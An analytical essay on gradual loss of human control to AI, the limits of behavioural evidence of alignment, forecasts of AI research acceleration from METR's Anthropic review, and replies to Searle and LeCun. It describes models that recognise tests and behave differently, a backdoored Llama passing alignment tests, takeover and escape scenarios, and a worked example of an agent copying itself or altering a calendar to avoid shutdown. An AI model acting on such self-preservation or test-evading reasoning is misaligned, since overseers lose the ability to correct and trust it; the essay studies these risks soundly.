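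Life during this period could be very good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, whose citizens still vote but have less and less influence over what happens. Christiano expects people to really get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers to disagree about whether anything is wrong.

All of these things would look the same if AI stayed safe, so people would need to measure influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures measure how much people have handed over, but they could be just as high if the AI were trustworthy. Testing whether people can still overrule the systems would be more informative. For example, a hospital could run without AI for a week, or a ministry could see whether its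 departments carry out an order that their AI systems advised against.

In the early years, institutions can probably take work back from AI if something goes wrong, because plenty of people still know how to do it. Later this becomes harder but not impossible, and a frightened country might well do it anyway. The loss of control would be permanent only if something stopped people from taking the work back.

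Christiano suggests two reasons why people might not pull back from AI. The first is that a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. The second, which he argued in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), is that people will eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems will be doing almost everything and won't want them reversed. This second reason depends on what AI systems want, so relying on them is much less dangerous if alignment succeeds. Rival countries could also reduce the pressure to compete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes that each insist on the other keeping humans in control of its forces. That could make both safer, though they would need some way to check that the other was doing so.

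Christiano thinks that if dependence on AI leads to a sudden collapse, it will most likely happen during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, a few automated systems fail, which exposes others to conditions they weren't trained for, and people find they can no longer run things themselves.

### When people can no longer check the work

Developers train AI partly on people's judgements of its work, which works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Christiano worries about what happens when they can't. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because people can easily check whether he did. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because nobody can quickly judge how well it helped. Similarly, an AI that helps the police could reduce reported crimes by discouraging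 people from reporting them.

For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures becomes so complicated that they need AI to do it, and they have to judge that AI by some simple measure too. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pictures a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. Hardly anyone in that world could tell whether the AI's work was good.

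A failure of oversight can look like progress. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pieces of an AI's work and catches eight of the ten that are wrong. The next version gets five wrong, but its mistakes are more convincing and the reviewer catches one. Known errors have fallen from eight to one, while undetected errors have doubled from two to four.

Researchers have seen both parts of this problem on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that the systems' answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A long run of good results would presumably lead more people to view AI favourably.

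People living through this would see higher ratings and fewer complaints, just as they would if AI were really improving. They could eventually tell the difference from results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether patients recover and bridges stay up, but those can take years. A quicker method is to plant known errors in the AI's work and measure what share of them reviewers catch. In the example above, that share would fall from 80% to 20% even as the AI's record seemed to improve.

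Many researchers would reply that developers learn how to fix AI as people use it, and there is evidence for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that leading models now make fewer false statements and that studying incidents has helped developers specify what they want from a system. Existing safety methods could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents, so part of the problem is that companies don't always apply what they know.

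But developers can only learn from faults that someone notices. Christiano adds that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them of a disaster. AI could help people check AI, though he warns that people who depend on an automated checker have to worry about whether it is trustworthy. Carlsmith says a related obstacle to using AI for safety research is that people may be unable to tell whether the research is any good.

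### What good early behaviour proves

Good behaviour is evidence that an AI is safe only to the extent that an unsafe AI would have behaved worse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is safe after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe.

Suppose a safe system behaves well in 95% of periods, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and a system that is concealing its goals behaves well in 90%. One good period multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who was 50% sure the system was safe should now be about 51% sure. Someone who started at 10% should move to 10.5%, and someone who started at 90% should move to 90.5%. A good period therefore does almost nothing to settle the disagreement between those last two people.

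Suppose researchers have a test that a safe system passes 95% of the time and a concealing one 30%. The table shows how much each kind of evidence should change the mind of someone who starts at 50%. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance if safe | Chance if concealing | Odds of safety multiply by | New chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period of good behaviour | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
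| One period of bad behaviour | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Passing the test | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Failing the test | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 7% |
| Passing the test, if a concealing system recognises it half the time | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |

The last row assumes that a concealing system passes 90% of the time when it recognises the test and 30% when it doesn't.

A long record seems as if it should help more. If the periods were independent, 12 good ones in a row would multiply the odds by 1.9 and bring the chance of safety to about 66%. But some systems may be much better at concealment than others. Suppose half of the concealing systems never slip and the other half slip in 20% of periods, which still averages 90% good behaviour. Twelve good periods then multiply the odds by only 1.01, because the clumsy systems have mostly given themselves away and the perfect ones remain. After 24, a spotless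 record counts against the system, since a safe one would probably have made an honest mistake by then. (This assumes that safe systems keep making mistakes at the same rate, and real ones may improve.)

A good test is therefore stronger evidence than years of ordinary use, provided the system doesn't recognise it. In *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers modified Meta's Llama 3 to detect signs of a test. The modified model behaved just like an aligned model in standard tests and followed different rules elsewhere. More tests of the same recognisable kind would not have exposed it, because an aligned model would pass them equally often, so the results would not change the odds that the model was aligned. The paper concludes that researchers also need to look inside a model.

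Examining models' internal activity has already proved useful by showing that one model's good test scores partly reflected its awareness of the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that showed almost no misalignment in tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more.

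A safe system can also fail the test. As its title suggests, the same paper attributes some apparent misalignment to models performing for researchers. If a safe system failed 35% of the time because it was acting as it thought the experimenters wanted, a failure would only halve the odds that the system was safe, making it no more informative than a single period of bad behaviour in ordinary use.

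## How long could the good period last?

Estimates of how long the good period could last range from less than a year to several decades. People who expect months think AI will soon speed up its own development enormously. People who expect decades think that something such as a shortage of chips or data will hold AI back, or that institutions will be slow to hand over their work to it.

### A formula for the gap

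In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how far apart two levels of capability are and how fast AI improves. Suppose AI starts to bring broad benefits at the first level and could take control from people at the second, which is k times as high. If capability doubles every d months, AI takes d × log₂(k) months to get from the first level to the second, because it has to double log₂(k) times.

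If k is 100, AI time horizons must double about 6.6 times. The gap is then about 24 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, or 46.5 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and the gap for k = 100 falls to about 18 months. On this assumption, the gap stays below 36 months however large k is.

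| k | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Every doubling takes seven months | Doublings start at 3.6 months and get 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 46.5 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 36 months | 70 months | 23 months |
| 10,000 | 48 months | 93 months | 27 months |

A mistake about k matters less than a mistake about d. Doubling d doubles the gap, but raising k from 10 to 10,000 only quadruples it, even if the doubling time stays constant.

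Part of the good period may already be over. Suppose that broad benefits began in spring 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and that AI could take control once its time horizon reached 100 hours. The time horizon has since grown to 27 hours, which is 4.8 of the 6.6 doublings needed, and the rest would take about seven months. If the threshold were 1,000 hours, the remaining doublings would take about 19 months. Both thresholds are invented, and time horizons may be the wrong measure, since a model can complete long software tasks and still lack other skills that a takeover would require.

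Nobody has measured k, and it may differ from one benefit to another. AI could help with programming early on, while a cure for most cancers may require far more capable AI. If a benefit requires more capability than taking control does, k is less than 1 and the formula gives a negative gap, meaning people would lose control before they got that benefit. k also changes whenever people improve security or give AI more access. If people lose control gradually, k may hardly matter, because they can hand important decisions to quite ordinary systems.

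### What METR found at Anthropic

The doubling time depends partly on how much AI is helping with AI research, and the best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent just over 11 weeks there between mid-August and late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. It also saw forecasts of a future model's results, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

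METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

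When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was set too low.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

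METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes contributed in late 2025. That share is the most important number for the length of the gap, because only the acceleration that comes from AI can reinforce itself. It is also the hardest number to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

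METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that much of what Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore have to take this part of METR's conclusion largely on trust. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, when fast progress might attract buyers, but that its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

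METR published a second report on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic already has.

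### Why doubling progress takes so much extra work

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to do so by more than the total. For example, if they normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
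2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, then algorithms improve with the square root of labour. Making them improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold.

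A tenfold speed-up achieves more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which seems to support the estimate, but only if they can judge their own productivity accurately.

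### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project combined METR's two estimates into one figure, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. This is consistent with multiplying the effects of the different causes. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which together give a factor of two.

Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

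| Method | How it works | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with a focus on AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Extends the growing boost to research from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
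| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks AI has automated, and how fully | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought | Assumes that better software alone can set off runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Extends the exponential growth in how much faster employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

A simpler calculation that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how the last method works. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. He assumed that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The same calculation gives only four more months if it starts from the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's employees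 reported in October, so the method depends heavily on what employees say about themselves.

The agreement between the six dates is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on METR's estimates or Anthropic's data. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The February 2027 date also comes from less than 4% of the simulations, even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, and those few may be unusual in other ways. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They have some possible explanations for why the model was wrong but no firm conclusion. However, some of the simpler methods ignore further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late.

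The arrival of SAR could shorten the good period by speeding up the remaining doublings, though it would not end the period by itself. If AI still needed three doublings before it could take control, they would take almost 11 months at today's rate, but three months if each took one month.

### Doubts about the speed-up

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR's report, but he later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he suggests that a large part of the acceleration may come from computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. According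 to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual amount of computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped no more than before.

Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. The 12-fold figure comes from Slack polls that people answered with emoji. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. He expects few of those researchers would agree.

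OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the newest AI speeds up labour by a factor of only about 1.3, and overall progress by 10–12%. These figures measure the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI, but GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after METR's baseline period ended, so it is a reasonable comparison for progress since then.

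Together, these two explanations give a speed-up of about 1.4 (1.24 from extra experiments times 1.11 from AI's help). That is below METR's main estimate of two, but it matches the figure METR got when it included all developers, and it is within METR's stated range, which starts at 1.3. So the public evidence doesn't rule out that AI helps only modestly. METR's case for a larger role is mostly in the redacted parts.

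Self-reports have probably been too high before. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their speed-up at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which contains Greenblatt's model, gave a best guess of about 1.55 times. It also suggested that well-informed employees thought the true figure was closer to 1.5 than to four.

Competition between companies also suggests that AI's help is not yet decisive. If it were, the company with the best internal models should be widening its lead, but Google DeepMind, which Tadepalli had dismissed as a contender, has nearly caught up on public benchmarks. He admits that it may still be behind on unreleased models.

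Anthropic may also have sped up only once, by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI made a similar jump in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents with it, because they weren't good enough then. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling time may now stay where it is, and the constant-rate columns of the gap table are more realistic than the accelerating one.

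### Doubts about what comes after SAR

Tadepalli argues that even if METR is right about AI research, its report doesn't address whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly become superhuman at everything else. Such an AI might have little data on negotiating a treaty or managing a hospital, and could have to collect it at the pace of real negotiations and hospital operations. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) raised a similar doubt in May, noting that AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research.

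Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, because a superhuman researcher could build AI that learns other subjects better. Nobody has tested either view, since SAR doesn't exist yet. Even a slow step would lengthen the good period only if taking control required broad expertise, and Paul Christiano thinks it may not. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of controlling it. Skill at hacking and planning might be enough to take control, and AI research already involves a lot of programming and planning.

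### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose each 1% improvement in AI helps researchers find a further s% improvement, and so on. If s is 0.2, the later improvements are 0.2%, 0.04% and so on, and the total, including the original 1%, is 1.25%. For any s below 1, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the original improvement. If s is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and progress continues without outside help. Naam's estimate corresponds to an s of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would speed up progress by only 11–25%.

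By the same calculation, a 1.7-fold speed-up implies an s of about 0.41. This is at least twice Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because AI may be speeding up research a lot without being close to an explosion. But the calculation assumes that the loop has had time to take full effect, and if it hasn't, s is higher. s will also rise if AI takes over more of the research.

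Naam published his essay on September 27, less than six weeks before METR's report. He argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's findings are strong evidence against that claim. The findings do less to undermine his other arguments, which are that ideas are getting harder to find, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

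In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages: how much extra research labour a better AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited, and how much better AI becomes as a result. METR's report convinced him that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He revised his view of the second only slightly, since computing power could still become a bottleneck, and of the third a little more. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely but thinks it "could still go either way".

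Davidson's argument also implies that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up, but denies that AI provided much extra labour, has to explain the speed-up in another way. Either research has become more productive for the same effort, which would strengthen the third stage, or other inputs grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much its computing power for experiments grew.

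### Chips, power and factories

Physical limits are easier to understand than research productivity. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), a polemical post by the engineer George Hotz on his blog "the singularity is nearer", draws on his company's experience of making hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, and components warp or fail after 20 minutes. A ship from China takes three weeks, however intelligent its owner is, and making a chip takes about three months.

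A three-month wait for new chips is almost as long as time horizons take to double, so an AI that designed a better chip would be considerably more capable by the time it could run on one. New chip factories and large power stations usually take years to build. A gap of 24 months would leave time to make several batches of chips, but probably not to build a new factory.

Suppose the supply of computing power stopped growing. If better algorithms provide half of all progress and continued at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the gap for k = 100 from 24 months to 48. In practice the gap would probably be even longer, because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments.

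Evidence from Anthropic counts against the most extreme version of this argument, in which extra research labour is almost useless unless computing power grows faster. Progress there doubled although computing power for training grew no faster than before. Davidson finds a milder version more plausible, in which computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. That limit might prevent an explosion without adding much time. At three times today's pace, a doubling would take 1.2 months and the gap for k = 100 would be only eight months.

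Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not discover those without larger training runs. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Physical limits can also delay the benefits. New medicines need trials, and cheaper homes need builders and materials, but an AI could take over computer networks without any of these. If shortages of chips and factories delay the benefits more than they delay loss of control, they shorten the good period. But an AI that depends on people to repair power lines and replace broken servers has a reason to keep them around, and perhaps to delay taking control until robots can do the work.

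### Months, years or a generation

In November 2026, Christiano gave the shortest of the prominent estimates. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself. He told Patel that, without any slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover given that such an AI exists.

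*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which a group of AI agents inside a company escapes the company's control and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Häggström writes that this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stresses that Paul Christiano considers the timing highly uncertain. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same range and adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

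Christiano's 6 to 12 months are a warning about what could happen, not his best guess. By his figures, there is a two-in-three chance that no AI will be capable of overthrowing the government within a year, and about a 90% chance that none will take over next year. Other well-informed people expect more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

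| Account | Counting from | Length of the good period |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's warning | November 2026 | Possibly 6 to 12 months |
| Formula with k = 100, doublings getting 10% shorter | First broad benefits | 18 months |
| Formula with k = 100, 3.6-month doublings | First broad benefits | 24 months |
| Formula with k = 100, seven-month doublings | First broad benefits | 46.5 months |
| Gates | Machines doing many jobs | A few decades |
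| Slow dependence on AI | Widespread delegation | About a generation |

These lengths are measured from different starting points, so some are closer than they seem. If the good period began in spring 2025, a takeover 6 to 12 months after Christiano's warning would end it after roughly two to two and a half years. That is close to the formula's 24 months only by coincidence, because k = 100 is an arbitrary choice.

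Gates's figure of a few decades doesn't fit the recent trend. A gap of 25 years would contain 83 doublings at 3.6 months each, so k would have to be about 10²⁵. Even with seven-month doublings, k would be about eight trillion. If k is only 100, a 25-year gap requires capability to double only once every 45 months. Anyone who expects decades therefore has to expect either that progress will slow dramatically or that people will keep control of AI far more capable than they are.

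Slow dependence has a different timescale, which depends on how quickly institutions hand over decisions and how long people keep the skills to take them back. If organisations handed over 5% of their remaining important decisions to AI each year, AI would make half of their important decisions after about 14 years and three quarters after 27. At 20% a year, it would make half after about three years. Skills could disappear on a schedule similar to the slower case. If a profession stopped training newcomers and careers lasted 40 years, half of its experienced members would have retired after 20.

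A good period that long also requires that no sudden loss of control happens first. Christiano estimates a 10% chance of a takeover next year. If the risk stayed at 10% every year, people would have about a 4% chance of avoiding a takeover for 30 years. At 1% a year, that chance would be about 74%.

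## Does an AI need to be sentient to do harm on its own?

An AI probably doesn't need to be sentient to do harm on its own. It only has to choose actions by their expected results, and a program can do that without feeling anything. The philosopher John Searle argued that sentience is necessary. If he was right, the kind of takeover Christiano warns about can't happen, however capable AI becomes, and the only danger is that people will misuse it.

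### Searle's argument

Searle set out his view in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a 2014 essay in the New York Review of Books that reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The argument has three premises:

1. A machine can do harm on its own initiative only if it has motives.
2. Only a being with conscious experience can have motives.
3. Machines have no conscious experience.

If all three are true, no machine will ever do harm on its own initiative. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes Searle as saying that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognise, and denied only that computers would set out to do it themselves.

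Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour is all that matters. He agreed that nobody needs to care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought that worrying about a malicious superintelligence only makes sense if the malice is real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". The blog post *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) quotes a similar claim by the writer Michael Chorost: "To value something, an entity has to be able to feel something."

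Searle's support for the third premise comes from his 1980 Chinese room argument. In it, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His answers look fluent, but he understands none of them, and Searle thought the same was true of any computer that follows a program. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises the essay's related point that a computer can add 2 and 2 and print 4, but the 4 means nothing until a person interprets it.

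An AI doesn't have to be sentient to act on its own. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, wasn't conscious of the board or of anything else.

### LeCun's different claim

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, but for a reason unrelated to consciousness. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI never went through natural selection. They cite orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live largely solitary lives, and whose females don't seek dominance.

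LeCun and Zador think that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world, so proof that an AI had feelings would refute Searle's argument but not theirs.

LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't supply a goal. Bostrom agrees, and holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. They disagree about what a very capable system will do once people give it a goal.

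In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun was still unworried. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test AI. In Seoul later that month, he said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). These are reasons to feel safe with today's systems, but they may not hold for much more capable ones. Leaks in a sandbox also don't explain why an agent tried to get out.

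### Choosing actions without feeling anything

Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, replies to such arguments that the danger comes from "the ability to make high-quality decisions". A decision is high-quality in this sense if its expected results score well on the objective the designers specified, and a system can make such decisions without feeling anything.

An AI's objective may leave out things that people care about. Russell points out that when an objective depends on only some features of the world, the best solution often pushes the other features to extremes. If a delivery system's only objective is speed, for example, it has no reason to slow down for pedestrians.

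Staying switched on and gaining resources are instrumental goals that help with almost any objective. Steve Omohundro described such goals in 2008 as "basic AI drives", and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system that calculates the digits of pi could calculate more of them with another computer. A less obvious instrumental goal is to avoid changes to the original goal. If someone gives a translation system a different job, it will translate fewer pages, which is a bad result judged by its original goal.

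Suppose a company tells an agent to translate an archive, which will take 100 hours. After 40 hours, the agent reads an email saying that staff will switch it off that night and don't plan to restart it. The agent scores each possible action by how likely it is to get the whole archive translated, and takes the one with the highest score. The numbers are invented, and the last column shows what happens if the designers subtract 30 points when the agent copies itself.

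| Action | Chance of finishing the archive | Score | Score with a penalty for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on until staff switch it off | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Ask staff to wait | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Change the date in the staff calendar | 65% | 65 | 65 |
| Copy itself to another computer | 70% | 70 | 40 |

Without the penalty, the agent copies itself. It doesn't fear being switched off, and if being switched off somehow helped to finish the archive, it would choose that by the same calculation.

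The example shows that Searle's argument fails under either meaning of "motive", because he needs both premises to be true under the same one. If a motive has to be felt, the agent has none but still acts against its operators' wishes, so the premise that harm on a machine's own initiative requires motives is false. If a motive is whatever steers a system towards a result, the agent has one but feels nothing, so the premise that motives require experience is false. The example is compatible with Searle's claim that machines have no experience, because the agent in it has none.

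The company asked only for a translation, and nobody there chose or foresaw the copying. This weakens an objection that someone defending Searle could make, that the initiative was the company's because it set the task. Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, gives a similar example from chess. A program that adjusts itself by playing thousands of fast games may start moving both rooks to the same file, though no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this tendency a "z-desire", after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but feel nothing. A z-desire can help the program beat an opponent even if the program feels nothing.

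Häggström also argues from Searle's own concession that a computer could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some human brains produce plans to kill people, so a computer that reproduced their behaviour could produce such plans too, whether or not it felt any hatred.

Ordinary software has already done serious harm without malice. MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the program only malfunctioned and didn't make a plan or evade anyone who tried to stop it.

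### Knowing about itself without experience

The translation agent does need to know that it is the program that staff are about to switch off. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this situational awareness. It can sound like self-consciousness, but it means that a system can recognise what it is and its circumstances, and adjust its behaviour to fit.

Researchers measure situational awareness entirely from behaviour. In one test, they tell a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that answers in German has used a fact about itself correctly, but this doesn't show that the model is sentient, just as marking its own position on a map doesn't show that a phone is.

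Grey and Segerie conclude that a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are monitoring it and plan accordingly. They also define agency by behaviour that keeps steering towards a result despite obstacles. In their example, an AI that runs a company's supply chain might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computing power and resist being shut down at busy times, because these things keep deliveries on schedule.

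Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) uses the term "functional consciousness" for abilities of this kind. They will probably increase with intelligence, so they matter for safety even if no machine ever has subjective experience.

### Does a trained system use every useful means?

The reply to Searle shows only that an unfeeling system *could* resist being switched off. Many writers go further. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) states that an AI would likely prioritise its own continued operation whatever its ultimate purpose. This prediction about real systems needs more support than the observation that staying on is useful.

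In a public online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave a mathematical example in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the person would switch it off 1% of the time, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

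Zador objected that a real robot would have to consider retaliation. If pressing the button gave other people a 2% chance of stopping the robot, its chance of success would be 98% if it pressed and 99% if it didn't, so it would leave the person alone. Russell answered that he had only described the best solution to his own example.

Russell and Zador each have a point. Russell's example shows that a system needs no hatred or survival instinct to attack someone, but it doesn't show how often real systems will face such odds. Zador's objection gets weaker as AI becomes more capable, because retaliation is less of a threat to a system that people can't easily stop.

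LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once the coffee has arrived. This is true, and it makes short tasks with a clear end safer than open-ended ones such as running a company. But the translation agent has 60 hours of work left when it reads the email, so it does have a reason to stay on.

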